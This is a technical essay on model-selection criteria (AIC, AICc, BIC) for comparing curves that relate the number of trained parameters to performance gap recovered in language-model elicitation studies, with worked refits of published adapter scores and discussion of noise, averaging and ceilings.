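Researchers should treat the ceiling the same way in every curve that has one. In the list above, the saturating exponential has a fitted ceiling, while the logistic and the stretched exponential have theirs fixed at 1. If the data level off at 90%, the saturating exponential could fit better for that reason alone. It is better to fit each of these curves twice, once with a fixed ceiling and once with a fitted one.

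### Counting the constants and computing the criteria

Each of the six candidates has two constants. With Gaussian noise of unknown size, the fit also estimates the noise variance, so K = 3. Fitting a ceiling on the logistic raises its K to 4. With binomial noise, or with standard errors known from repeated runs, there is no variance to estimate, so each K is one lower.

The three criteria all start from the likelihood at the best fit and add a penalty:

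AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

BIC = K ln n − 2 ln L

A lower value is better. With Gaussian noise of equal spread, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a quantity that is the same for every curve, so the usual working form of AIC is

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2K

BIC has the same form with K ln n in place of 2K. The table below uses invented RSS values for three curves fitted to the same eight points, with PGR expressed as a fraction.

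| Curve | RSS | K | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling fixed at 1 | 0.0072 | 3 | −50.1 | −44.1 | −49.9 |
| Stretched exponential, ceiling fixed at 1 | 0.0090 | 3 | −48.3 | −42.3 | −48.1 |
| Logistic, fitted ceiling | 0.0050 | 4 | −51.0 | −37.7 | −50.7 |

For the first row, RSS/n is 0.0009, its natural logarithm is −7.01, and eight times that is −56.1. Adding 2K = 6 gives an AIC of −50.1. The negative sign doesn't matter, because only the differences in AIC between curves are meaningful.

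AIC and BIC are slightly lower for the logistic with a fitted ceiling, but AICc is 6.4 lower for the one with a fixed ceiling. The results differ because there are few data points. The next table shows how much a fitted ceiling, which raises K from 3 to 4, must reduce the RSS to lower each criterion.

| Data points | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28% | 99% | 26% |
| 8 | 22% | 69% | 23% |
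| 10 | 18% | 45% | 21% |
| 20 | 10% | 15% | 14% |
| 50 | 4% | 5% | 8% |

For a typical table of six to ten values of N, AICc penalizes extra constants far more than AIC or BIC does, although BIC has a reputation for being the strictest of the three. BIC's penalty per constant is ln n, which is 1.95 at n = 7 and 2.08 at n = 8, so it exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 only when there are at least eight points. It exceeds AICc's penalty for this extra constant only once n reaches 22.

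Of the three criteria, only AICc gives different comparisons between curves if the noise variance is left out of the parameter count K. The omission lowers every K by one, and this change cancels when AIC or BIC values are subtracted. With AICc and eight points, it reduces the added penalty for fitting a ceiling from 9.3 to 5.6. When n = K + 1, the AICc formula divides by zero, which means there are too few points to support the curve.

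### What each criterion estimates

A fitted curve follows some of the noise in its own data, so it fits those data better than it would fit new ones. Hirotugu Akaike, who introduced AIC in the early 1970s, showed that this advantage averages about 2K on the scale of −2 ln L when the data are plentiful and the model is reasonably close to the truth. AIC adds 2K to −2 ln L to correct for this advantage, and so estimates how badly the curve would predict new measurements from the same process. Here, those measurements would be new training runs at the same values of N, so a low AIC is little evidence that a curve will predict well beyond the tested range.

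AIC's 2K penalty is too small when there are few data points. Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai showed in 1989 how AICc corrects for this in regression and time-series models. The correction is exact for linear regression with Gaussian noise if the fitted model includes the true one, but only approximate for S-shaped curves. AICc is still a better default than plain AIC when n is around eight.

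Unlike AIC, BIC is based on the evidence for a model, which is the probability of the data averaged over the possible values of the model's constants. Gideon Schwarz took this approach in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (1978). The average is weighted by a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each value before we see the data. A curve that fits well only for a very narrow range of constants has less evidence than one that fits equally well over a broad range. BIC approximates −2 times the log evidence under a weak prior, one with about as much information as a single data point.

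BIC's approximation to the log evidence leaves out terms that do not grow with the number of observations. These terms can matter when there are only eight observations, though they hardly matter when there are thousands. An error of 1 in the log evidence changes the odds between two curves by a factor of 2.7.

Ferrer-i-Cancho (2025), in *The exponential distribution of the order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective and noun*, used both AICc and BIC to choose between exponential and power-law curves for the number of languages that prefer each of the 24 possible orders of words such as "these three big houses". Ferrer-i-Cancho considers BIC more useful for finding the correct model and AIC more useful for predicting new observations. One reason is that with enough data BIC settles on the true model if it is among the candidates, while AIC can still choose one that is too complicated. The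 true curve for scores against N may well be none of the six, so AIC is easier to defend here because it is meant for prediction.

### Reading the differences

Differences in AIC can be turned into Akaike weights. If Δ is the amount by which a curve's AIC or AICc exceeds the lowest value in the comparison, then

weight = exp(−Δ/2) / (sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all the curves)

In the example, the AICc values give the logistic with a fixed ceiling a Δ of 0 and a weight of 69%, the stretched exponential 1.8 and 28%, and the logistic with a fitted ceiling 6.4 and 3%. Burnham and Anderson interpret a weight as the support for a curve being the best predictor among those compared, which is different from the probability that the curve is true.

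Weights also depend on how many similar curves are in the comparison. Adding a log-normal curve that fits these data exactly as well as the fixed-ceiling logistic would lower the logistic's weight from 69% to 41%. The difference in AIC or BIC between two curves does not depend on which other curves are included.

The quantity exp(ΔBIC/2) is an approximate Bayes factor, the factor by which the data should shift the odds between two curves. The BICs of the logistic and the stretched exponential with fixed ceilings differ by 1.8, so the factor is about 2.4. If the two curves were considered equally likely beforehand, the odds should now be about 2.4 to 1 for the logistic, a probability of about 71%.

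The customary thresholds for AIC come from Burnham and Anderson, who suggest that a curve within 2 of the lowest AIC has substantial support, one 4 to 7 above it has considerably less, and one more than 10 above it has essentially none. Those for BIC come from *Bayes Factors* (1995), in which Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery work with twice the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which ΔBIC approximates. They call a value below 2 "not worth more than a bare mention", 2 to 6 positive evidence, 6 to 10 strong and above 10 very strong. The cutoffs of 2, 6 and 10 correspond to Bayes factors of roughly 3, 20 and 150.

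Both sets of thresholds are conventions, and neither accounts for errors in the noise model. The 1.8 in the example is too small under either set to justify choosing one curve over another.

### Equal numbers of constants

When two curves have the same K, their penalties are identical and cancel. The difference between them is then the same for all three criteria:

ΔAIC = ΔAICc = ΔBIC = n ln(RSS₂/RSS₁)

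In the example, the logistic beats the stretched exponential by 8 ln(0.0090/0.0072) = 1.8 on each criterion. All six candidates as listed have K = 3, so the criteria rank them by RSS alone. If a paper reports in this case that the logistic wins "by AIC, AICc and BIC", the agreement is no stronger evidence than one of the criteria alone. R², the share of the variation in the scores that a curve explains, adds no evidence either, because it also ranks curves fitted to the same data by RSS.

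The word-order study illustrates both situations. For its older data set of 276 languages, the one-constant exponential beat the one-constant power law by 43.7 on both AICc and BIC. The study also fitted exponentials with a second constant, which set how many of the 24 orders could occur. For the newer data set of 576 languages, the two-constant exponential was better by 1.7 on AICc, but the one-constant exponential was better by 2.7 on BIC. Whether the criteria agree is informative only when the models have different numbers of constants, where it shows how much the result depends on the penalty.

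### Repeated runs

An experiment with ten values of N and five seeds at each has 50 scores, and the comparison depends heavily on whether n is 10 or 50. If one curve's RSS is 1.2 times another's, then n ln 1.2 is 1.8 for n = 10 and 9.1 for n = 50. The Bayes factor rises from 2.5 to 95, which changes the evidence from barely worth mentioning to strong.

Counting all 50 runs as separate data points is right only if their errors are independent. In the worst case, the five runs at each N are near-copies. Both curves' RSS is then five times as large, so the ratio stays at 1.2, but n rises from 10 to 50 without any new information. Real runs fall somewhere between copies and independent measurements. Runs at the same N usually share a learning rate, and they may also share one random choice of trainable parameters, in which case an unlucky choice lowers all five scores.

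A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough correction. If the errors of runs at the same N have correlation ρ, then m runs count as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five runs at each N and ρ = 0.5, there are effectively 1.7 independent runs per value of N, or 17 in total, and the difference between the curves falls from 9.1 to 3.0. This correlation is hard to estimate from a small experiment, so the simplest safe approach is to average the runs at each N and set n to the number of distinct N values.

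Related languages cause a similar problem in the word-order study, because two languages may have inherited the same preferred word order from a common ancestor. When each of the 576 languages was counted separately, the one-constant power law had an AICc 69.4 higher than the best curve's. When Ferrer-i-Cancho used counts adjusted for family and geography, which reduce the total to about 217, the gap was 49.5. The two exponentials were closer to each other, and the adjustment changed which had the lower BIC, from the simpler one to the one with two constants, though only by 0.6.

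Averaging runs discards the spread between them, which carries useful information about noise. It also raises R² because less scatter remains. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared a fit based on one seed per setting with a fit to pooled results from three seeds, and attributed the pooled fit's marginally higher R² to this effect. A higher R² from averaged data therefore isn't evidence for a better curve.

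A researcher can preserve the information in the spread between runs by using it to calculate a standard error for each average. When the standard errors are known in advance, −2 ln L is the sum of (residual/standard error)² plus a constant. More seeds then strengthen the comparison only as far as they shrink those errors.

This also gives a way to judge an experiment before running it. In the earlier noiseless example, a stretched exponential fitted to six points from a logistic missed them by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the squared misses add up to about 42. If each average of three seeds has an independent standard error of 3 points, the logistic will lead by about 42/9 = 4.7 on average. But the lead would vary between experiments, and the stretched exponential would win about one time in seven. With seven seeds per point, the logistic's average lead would be about 11, and the stretched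 exponential would win about one time in twenty.

Once the data are collected, resampling shows how stable a result is. In one set of experiments, Kane and colleagues averaged five training seeds at each fraction of trained parameters and put intervals on their scores with a bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the existing results to simulate new experiments. To compare curves, a researcher can redraw the runs at each N, refit every candidate curve and record the difference in AIC each time. With only three seeds the method is crude, because one redraw in nine consists of the same run three times.

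### Checking the residuals

AIC and BIC rank the six candidates but can't show whether any of them fits well, because one will come first even if all are poor. Kearns, for example, used two kinds of evidence to compare models of language-model ability: complexity-penalized fit measures against one type of rival, and accuracy on benchmarks left out of the fit against another.

When the standard errors are known, the sum of (residual/standard error)² can be used to test whether a curve fits at all. If it does, the sum should be close to the number of points minus the number of curve constants, which is 6 for eight points and a two-constant curve. A sum above 12.6 would then occur by chance only about one time in twenty, so it suggests that the curve is wrong or the noise is underestimated. A sum far below 6 suggests that the standard errors are too large.

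Plotting the residuals against log N can show what has gone wrong. Negative residuals in the lower half of the rise and positive ones in the upper half mean that the data rise more steeply than the fitted curve. One sharp change of sign may mark a switch between adapter methods. If the residuals are much larger at small N, the assumption of equal noise is wrong and the fit should be repeated with weights.

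It also helps to refit all the curves with one value of N left out at a time. With eight points, a single badly tuned run at N = 1 can determine whether a logistic or a stretched exponential scores better. If the best-scoring curve changes when that point is removed, it would be worth repeating the run.

### The NeurIPS study's own comparison

The abstract of *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* states that a logistic curve "fits the relationship" between the number of trained parameters and the performance gap recovered. It gives no equation, mentions no other curve and reports no AIC, BIC or other measure of fit. The abstract therefore supports the claim that a logistic describes the results reasonably well, but not the stronger claim that it does so better than a stretched exponential or a log-normal curve would.

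Anyone who wants to rely on the stronger claim should check the following in the paper and its data:

- **The equation.** The horizontal variable should be log N, and the floor and ceiling may be fixed or fitted. A logistic with both fitted has K = 5 under Gaussian noise, so AICc requires at least seven points.
- **The rivals.** A win over a straight line or an unbounded power law says little, because neither levels off. The stretched exponential is a much harder test.
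- **The number of points.** What counts is the number of different values of N for each model and task, and especially how many lie on the steep part of the curve and below it.
- **Averages or best scores.** The abstract describes the parameter counts as upper bounds on the minimum needed. If the plotted scores are the best of several runs, they will tend to lie above the average, and by more where the runs vary more, so noise with a fixed spread around an average curve is a poor model for them.
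- **The likelihoods or RSS values.** With these and n, a reader can recompute every criterion. A value of R² close to 1 is no substitute, because several of the candidates would probably reach it.

It also matters whether the study fitted each task separately or pooled the data. If the fits are separate, their AIC values can be added across tasks. A lead of 1 for the logistic on each of ten tasks then adds up to a lead of 10, even though no single task is enough to distinguish the curves. Adding the values is legitimate if the tasks supply independent evidence, but less so if all ten used the same pretrained model and the same random choice of parameters. The same total could also come from a lead of 19 on one task and a deficit of 1 on each of the other nine, so the results for each task should be reported as well.

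## A worked comparison on published scores

The abstract of *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* contains no scores to refit, but Morris and colleagues published a table just large enough to demonstrate the whole fitting procedure. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning on the hardest tier of a set of math problems, using adapters of several sizes, and tested every model on six benchmarks.

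The 3B Instruct model's scores are the best of the three sets for fitting curves. They cover six adapter sizes, and the smallest recovers only 29% of the gap, so they include part of the lower half of the rise. The 7B Instruct model already recovers 66% at its smallest size, and the 7B Math model has only four sizes.

| Trained parameters | Average of six benchmarks | PGR | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
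| 0 (untrained) | 32.7 | 0% | 2.1 |
| 16 | 37.1 | 29% | 3.0 |
| 63 | 39.9 | 47% | 7.3 |
| 252 | 45.0 | 80% | 13.3 |
| 504 | 46.1 | 88% | 16.7 |
| 8,064 | 45.2 | 82% | 10.0 |
| 129,024 | 46.9 | 93% | 10.0 |
| 3,085,846,528 (full fine-tuning) | 48.0 | 100% | 15.0 |

The gap is 15.3 points, so one point on the average equals about 6.5 percentage points of PGR. All the fits below are new calculations from these published scores, as the paper does not compare the candidate curves.

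### Six curves with two constants each

The table has no standard errors, so the fits use ordinary least squares on PGR, which weights every point equally. With its ceiling fixed at 1, the logistic fits best at N50 = 57 and k = 0.76. It predicts 28%, 52%, 76%, 84%, 98% and 100% at the six sizes. The measured values differ from these by about 1, −5, 5, 4, −16 and −7 percentage points, for an RSS of 0.0366. With six points and K = 3 (two constants and the noise variance), AIC is 6 ln(0.0366/6) + 6 = −24.6.

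The same steps for the other candidates give the table below. Every curve has the same K, so the differences in the last column are the same for AIC, AICc and BIC.

| Curve | Best-fitting constants | RSS | Difference from the lowest AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating exponential, fitted ceiling | A = 0.86, τ = 69 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Power-law approach to 1 | c = 2.0, α = 0.36 | 0.033 | 2.5 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1 | N50 = 57, k = 0.76 | 0.037 | 3.1 |
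| Stretched exponential, ceiling 1 | τ = 120, β = 0.56 | 0.041 | 3.7 |
| Straight line in log N | a = 0.28, b = 0.145 | 0.115 | 9.9 |
| Unbounded power law | a = 0.42, b = 0.075 | 0.141 | 11.2 |

The logistic beats the unbounded power law by 8.1 and the straight line by 6.9, so a comparison with only those two would show a clear win for the logistic. But the logistic trails both the saturating exponential and the power-law approach, and it leads the stretched exponential by only 0.6. These scores favor curves that level off over curves that don't, but they are much weaker evidence about which leveling-off curve is right.

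The saturating exponential's lead of 3.1 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4.7, which is "positive" evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. However, 70% of the logistic's RSS comes from the single score at N = 8,064. The exponential avoids that miss by leveling off at 86%, but it fits badly at the other end, predicting 18% for 16 parameters when the measured value is 29%.

The fitted logistic also gives estimates in the ranges suggested by the NeurIPS study's abstract, with an N50 of 57 (between 10 and 100) and an N95 of about 2,700 (in the thousands). The N95 match does not confirm the study, though, because that estimate comes from the assumed ceiling rather than from any measurement. No adapter in the table reached 95%, even with 129,024 parameters.

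### Fixed and fitted ceilings

The comparison so far is uneven because only the saturating exponential has a fitted ceiling. The next table shows all four leveling-off curves, each with a fixed ceiling and with a fitted one.

| Curve | Ceiling | RSS | K | AIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-law approach | 1 | 0.033 | 3 | −25.2 | −13.2 |
| Logistic | 1 | 0.037 | 3 | −24.6 | −12.6 |
| Stretched exponential | 1 | 0.041 | 3 | −24.0 | −12.0 |
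| Saturating exponential | 1 | 0.085 | 2 | −21.5 | −17.5 |
| Stretched exponential | 0.88, fitted | 0.010 | 4 | −30.6 | 9.4 |
| Saturating exponential | 0.86, fitted | 0.022 | 3 | −27.7 | −15.7 |
| Logistic | 0.90, fitted | 0.016 | 4 | −27.4 | 12.6 |
| Power-law approach | 0.92, fitted | 0.028 | 4 | −24.3 | 15.7 |

With every ceiling fixed at 1, the power-law approach has the lowest AIC and the saturating exponential the highest. When the ceilings are fitted instead, the power-law approach has the highest. Fitting the ceiling lowers the logistic's AIC by 2.8, to within 0.3 of the saturating exponential's. It lowers the stretched exponential's AIC by about 6.5, from 0.6 above the logistic's to 3.1 below it.

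That reversal is consistent with the earlier warning that a ceiling set too high can favor the logistic. When both ceilings are free parameters, the fit depends more on the first four points, which the stretched exponential follows more closely than the logistic does.

AICc gives a completely different answer. The free-ceiling logistic has an AICc 25 higher than the fixed-ceiling one, because freeing the ceiling cuts the RSS by only 55%, and with six points it would take a 99% cut to justify the extra constant. The lowest AICc in the table belongs to the saturating exponential with its ceiling at 1, which has a single constant and misses the score at N = 8,064 by 18 percentage points. Even a horizontal line at 70%, which ignores N, has a lower AICc than the straight line in log N (−9.4 against −5.7). With six points, AICc depends mostly on the number of constants, so it is a sensible warning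 about the size of the data set but little help in choosing a shape.

The saturating exponential also has one fewer fitted constant than the logistic, because its steepness on the log axis is fixed, while the logistic's k is fitted. Setting k = 1, the value given by the earlier derivation from a mixture of exponentials, removes this difference. If the ceiling is still fitted, both curves have K = 3, and the logistic is better by 1.7 on every criterion. If the ceiling is also set to 1, the logistic becomes N/(N + 61), and its AICc of −21.5 is lower than any in the table.

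The logistic, the saturating exponential and the stretched exponential each rank first under a different defensible set of choices. A researcher should make these choices before seeing the scores. Setting k = 1 here is suspect because the best-fitting k with a free ceiling is also 1.00, so the scores may have influenced the choice.

### Two questions on a 30-question test

PGR fell from 88% at 504 parameters to 82% at 8,064 because the AIME score dropped from 16.7 to 10.0, a difference of two questions out of 30. AIME is one of six equally weighted benchmarks, so this drop alone would have lowered the average by 1.1 points, which is more than the average actually fell.

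Without AIME, the average of the other five benchmarks rises at every step, and the six PGRs become 32%, 48%, 80%, 83%, 85% and 98%. Refitting the two-constant curves to these values roughly halves the RSS of the logistic, from 0.037 to 0.019, and of the power-law approach, from 0.033 to 0.018. The saturating exponential's RSS rises from 0.022 to 0.036 because its ceiling of about 87% is now too low for the last point. The logistic's AIC goes from 3.1 worse than the exponential's to 4.0 better.

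Dropping a benchmark after seeing the results is a bad way to choose a curve, but if the ranking of the curves depends on two competition questions, we can't treat it as a finding about language models.

Other work also shows that AIME scores are unstable. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a family of training methods, warns that scores can differ by up to fifteen points between two random seeds for generating answers. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) compares LlMBO with GRPO on the 7B Qwen2.5 base model, using greedy decoding. On AIME, LlMBO scored 4.4 points lower than GRPO with one trained parameter, 5.6 points higher with two and 1.1 points lower with four. On GSM8K, its score ranged only from 1.0 point below GRPO's to 0.8 points above.

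The 3B model's scores also seem to mix two ways of testing. A single attempt at the 30 AIME questions can only give a multiple of 3.3%, and a single attempt at AMC, another competition set that apparently has 40 questions, can only give a multiple of 2.5%. The four larger adapters' scores all fit these steps, but most of the scores for the untrained model, the two smallest adapters and full fine-tuning don't. The most likely explanation is that the four larger adapters' scores come from single attempts and the others are averages of several, which would make the points on the plateau the noisiest in the table.

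By a rough calculation, binomial noise from one attempt at each AIME and AMC question gives the six-benchmark average a standard error of 1.6 points at N = 8,064, or about 10 percentage points of PGR. If every point had that standard error, the logistic would trail the saturating exponential by 1.3 instead of 3.1. The squared standardized residuals would sum to 2.0 for the exponential, 3.3 for the logistic, 10.5 for the straight line and 12.9 for the unbounded power law. With six points and two constants, a sum above 9.5 should occur about one time in twenty if the fitted curve is correct. All the leveling-off curves pass this test, while the straight line and the unbounded power law fail it. Because binomial noise can be an overestimate, as explained earlier, this calculation checks the ranking but does not replace repeated runs.

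### How many parameters the largest adapters really had

Even the conclusion that the curve levels off depends on a detail of the method. Morris and colleagues kept two frozen directions per weight matrix in their main experiments, so TinyLoRA changes each matrix through a 2 × 2 grid. The grids for the 3B model's 252 adapted matrices have 1,008 entries in total. Training therefore can't move the model in more than 1,008 independent directions, no matter how many parameters it can change.

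If the two largest adapters were built this way, their extra parameters were redundant. The table does not list the method used for them. The paper's description of its GSM8K runs suggests that adapters with more than about a thousand parameters used LoRA-XS. But unshared LoRA-XS trains a square number of parameters per matrix, and the totals of 8,064 and 129,024 come to 32 and 512 per matrix, which are not squares. A larger frozen grid with some sharing could produce these counts, and the extra parameters would then not be redundant.

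The difference is large enough to check before trusting any fit. Plotting both adapters at N = 1,008 reduces the RSS of the straight line in log N from 0.115 to 0.024, and the line then trails the saturating exponential by only 0.5. In that case, the plateau would mean that the adapter had no more independent directions to train, and it would not show the effect of adding more independent parameters.

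### The reference scores

The table attributes the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores to Zeng and colleagues, but they trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, not 3 billion. It is therefore unclear where the 32.7 and 48.0 that define PGR here come from, and whether the other rows were produced with the same prompts and scoring.

The untrained GSM8K score of 76.0 is already in doubt. Replacing it with 60, the upper limit implied elsewhere in the paper, would lower the untrained average by 2.7 points and raise PGR at N = 16 from 29% to 39%, with much smaller changes at the top of the curve. An error in the untrained average therefore mostly affects the part of the curve that best distinguishes the logistic from the exponential.

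We also can't use these scores to test the NeurIPS claim directly, because they come from small adapters trained by reinforcement learning, not from randomly chosen parameters. Both the choice of parameters and the training method can change the curve, so a better exponential fit in this table would not refute a logistic in the NeurIPS study.

### Measurements that would decide it

Testing more adapters below N = 16 would quickly rule out some of the candidate curves. At N = 4, the unbounded power law predicts a PGR of 46%, the straight line 37%, the stretched exponential 14%, the logistic 12%, the saturating exponential 5%, and the power-law approach to a ceiling −20%.

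Distinguishing the logistic, the saturating exponential and the stretched exponential requires precise measurements as well as a wide range of N. The logistic and the saturating exponential differ most at the lower end, near N = 16, by about 10 percentage points of PGR, or 1.5 points on the six-benchmark average. Several training runs there would help more than single runs at many new sizes. The logistic and the stretched exponential are so close at small N that the ceiling has to be estimated before they can be distinguished.

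To test whether the ceiling is real, a researcher could train ordinary LoRA adapters with one million to a hundred million parameters and repeat full fine-tuning, using a separate learning-rate sweep for each and the same test procedure throughout. If PGR reaches 100%, the fitted ceilings of 86% to 92% were noise or a limit of the small adapters. At the largest parameter counts, the two predictions differ by 14 percentage points of PGR, or 2.1 points in the average score.

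Averaging several attempts per question would reduce the noise from AIME without further training. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tested one trained model on AIME 2024 16 times, with eight attempts per question averaged in each test, and the 16 scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. In a six-benchmark average with a gap of 15.3 points, that adds about 2 percentage points of noise to PGR, compared with 6 for a single attempt per question at the accuracy in the table. Using a newer competition would also help, since *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory.

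According to the same review, even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, so the sweep needs a control that rewards correct and incorrect answers at random. If random rewards recover a third of the gap at N = 16, the lower part of the curve reflects something other than learning from correct answers. Repeating the sweep on a Llama or Mistral model would show whether the curve's shape is specific to Qwen.

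Kulkarni and colleagues have made many of these measurements, with repeated seeds at seven TinyLoRA sizes up to 256 parameters. They also kept two frozen directions per matrix, which allows 784 independent directions on the 7B Qwen2.5 model, so none of their TinyLoRA sizes reaches the limit. Full fine-tuning runs under the same conditions would provide a measured ceiling for converting their scores to PGRs.

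## Why the best-scoring curve may not be the true one

An information criterion can only rank the curves a researcher supplies, and one of them always comes first, even if none is right. More precise scores could therefore settle which of the six candidates fits best, but not whether that curve is the true one. If a logistic ranks above a straight line and an unbounded power law, this shows only that scores level off. Other curves that level off can also rank above those two, as three did in the worked comparison.

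### When the true curve is not on the list

Suppose that half of the performance gap comes from learning an answer format, with an N50 of 10, and the other half from a capability with an N50 of 10,000:

PGR = ½ × N/(N + 10) + ½ × N/(N + 10,000)

The table shows this curve without noise, alongside the best-fitting logistic (with its ceiling at 1) and the best-fitting straight line in log N.

| N | True PGR | Logistic | Straight line |
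|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 10.8% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| 100 | 45.9% | 39.6% | 41.3% |
| 1,000 | 54.1% | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| 10,000 | 75.0% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| 100,000 | 95.4% | 89.2% | 93.7% |

The straight line scores 7.2 better than the logistic on AIC, AICc and BIC, but it can't be the true curve because it passes 100% at about N = 230,000. It scores better because the true curve has a plateau in the middle that neither candidate can reproduce, and the line happens to come closer.

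Adding a two-step curve to the list would help, but it needs more constants. With six points, raising K from 3 to 4 improves AICc only if the RSS falls by at least 99%, so a wrong curve could still score better than the right one. A researcher who suspects two steps needs more values of N, especially around the plateau.

### Checking the winner against the scores

In the example, both fitted curves are too high at N = 1, too low at 10 and 100, too high at 1,000 and 10,000, and too low at 100,000. One noisy series could show that pattern by chance. But if ten independent tasks were all above their fitted curves at N = 100, noise alone would produce that result only about one time in a thousand. Plotting every task's residuals on the same axes therefore reveals misfits that can't be established from one task alone.

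Another check is to compare the best-scoring curve with a *saturated model*, which has a separate constant for each tested number of trained parameters and so matches the average score at each one. No curve can have a higher likelihood than this model. *Seer* (Kadie, 1995), a doctoral thesis on how classifiers improve with more training examples, divides the saturated model's log-likelihood by the curve's, so a perfect fit scores 1.

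That ratio can make a poor fit look good. On heart-disease data, a logistic scored 0.963, close to the 0.984 of a better curve, but its log-likelihood was 162 lower. That difference is partly exaggerated because Kadie reused the same test examples at different training sizes, so the errors were not independent, but it still shows the poor fit more clearly than the ratio does.

### Simulating the contest

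A simulation can show how often the criteria would pick the right curve from an experiment of a given size:

1. Fit every candidate to the real scores.
2. Treat one fitted curve as the truth, and generate new scores from it at the same values of N, with realistic noise from both the test questions and the training seeds.
3. Refit every candidate to the simulated scores and record which one wins.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times, then do the same with each of the other candidates as the truth.

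The result is a table of how often each true curve comes first, which psychologists call a *model recovery* study. For two curves with the same number of constants, a formula gives a rough answer without any simulation. Fit the wrong curve to noiseless data from the right one, and let D be the square root of the sum of its squared misses. If every average score has an independent standard error σ, then

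probability that the wrong curve wins ≈ Φ(−D/2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table applies this to the earlier example, in which PGR is 50% at N = 100 and 95% at N = 10,000, with six tested values from 1 to 100,000. D and σ are in percentage points of PGR.

| True curve | Rival | D | Rival wins with 3 seeds (σ = 3) | Rival wins with 7 seeds (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
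| Logistic | Stretched exponential | 6.5 | 14% | 5% |
| Stretched exponential | Logistic | 7.0 | 12% | 4% |
| Logistic | Log-normal | 1.7 | 39% | 34% |

The log-normal is by far the hardest alternative to rule out. With three seeds, comparing scores identifies the true curve only slightly more often than chance, and cutting the error rate to 5% would take about a hundred seeds at every value of N.

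Simulation also shows how large a lead to expect. With three seeds, the logistic's lead over the stretched exponential averages 4.7, as calculated earlier, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. A lead of 20 would therefore be suspiciously large. It would mean that either the noise is smaller than assumed or the scores come from a third curve that the stretched exponential fits even worse than the logistic does.

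The recovery table can also show that one curve is more flexible than another. AIC and BIC account for flexibility only by counting constants, but two curves with the same number of constants can differ in how many shapes they can fit. The more flexible curve will then score best too often on data generated from the other, making the table lopsided. In this example the first two rows are nearly even, so flexibility is not a serious concern for that pair.

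### When an average has a shape of its own

Suppose a researcher trains a model on ten tasks, and each one jumps from a PGR of 0% to 100% at a single value of N. The ten jumps come at 2, 8, 20, 45, 80, 120, 220, 500, 1,200 and 5,000 trained parameters. The average rises smoothly:

| N | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average PGR | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

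A logistic with N50 = 97 and k = 0.68 stays within 5 percentage points of every average. Its R² is 0.995, and it beats the straight line in log N by nearly 8 on every criterion. But no real task follows this curve, since the curve needs a more than 600-fold increase in N to rise from 10% to 90%, while every task makes that rise all at once.

At N = 1,000, eight tasks are at 100% and two are at zero. The average of 80% could mislead someone testing for a dangerous ability, because it might suggest that most of each ability has appeared. The task they care about most may be one of the two at zero.

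Averaging can also create plateaus. The two-step formula above can describe either a single task that a model masters in two stages or the average of two tasks that each follow a simple logistic, with N50s of 10 and 10,000. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), which covers learning in animals, people and machines, also warns that a plateau can come from averaging different learners or skills.

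Saturating exponentials also change shape when averaged across tasks. Suppose one task has τ = 10 and another τ = 100, both with a ceiling of 1. Training the first ten parameters closes 36% of the average gap to the ceiling, but training ten more after N = 100 closes only 10% of the remaining gap. In a single exponential, the two percentages would be equal. They differ here because the faster task has almost reached its ceiling by N = 100, so nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the slower one.

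With many tasks and a wide spread of τ, the average can look like a power law. Murre (2023) examined several distributions of learning rates and found that averaged exponentials tend towards a power function, and averaged power functions tend towards a different shape. Logarithmic curves keep their form when averaged. For the straight line in log N, this is because averaging several lines gives a line with their average intercept and slope.

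If tasks differ mainly in their N50s, a researcher can divide each task's N by its N50 before averaging. In the ten-task example, all the jumps would then line up and the average would be a single step. For saturating exponentials with a ceiling of 1, the geometric mean of the gaps between score and ceiling preserves the shape, but it fails if any measured gap is zero or negative. Fitting every task separately avoids the distortion from averaging but leaves noisier data. Because of this distortion, *The Shape of Learning Curves* recommends more work on individual curves, noting that some studies average hundreds or thousands of them.

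Elicitation research can't avoid averaging entirely, because even one model's score on one test is an average over questions, each of which may have its own threshold.

### The law of practice

Psychologists have had a long dispute of this kind. People get faster as they repeat a task, but the gains shrink over time. In 1981, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom examined about a dozen kinds of skill and proposed a general law of practice, in which response time falls as a power of the number of trials. They wrote that plotting the two on logarithmic axes "always yields a straight line, more or less", in a passage quoted by Kadie.

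Much of the evidence came from times averaged over many people. In 1997, Richard Anderson and Ryan Tweney showed that averaging exponential forgetting curves can produce data that a power function fits better than an exponential. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort reported that exponentials described individual learners' practice curves better than power functions did.

John Anderson (1999), a different psychologist, mentions a problem other than averaging. Heathcote and Mewhort had objected earlier that most power-law fits left out the intercept, which is the time that remains however much someone practices. The exponential might fit better with an intercept included. Similarly, choosing a fixed or a fitted ceiling can change the ranking of PGR curves.

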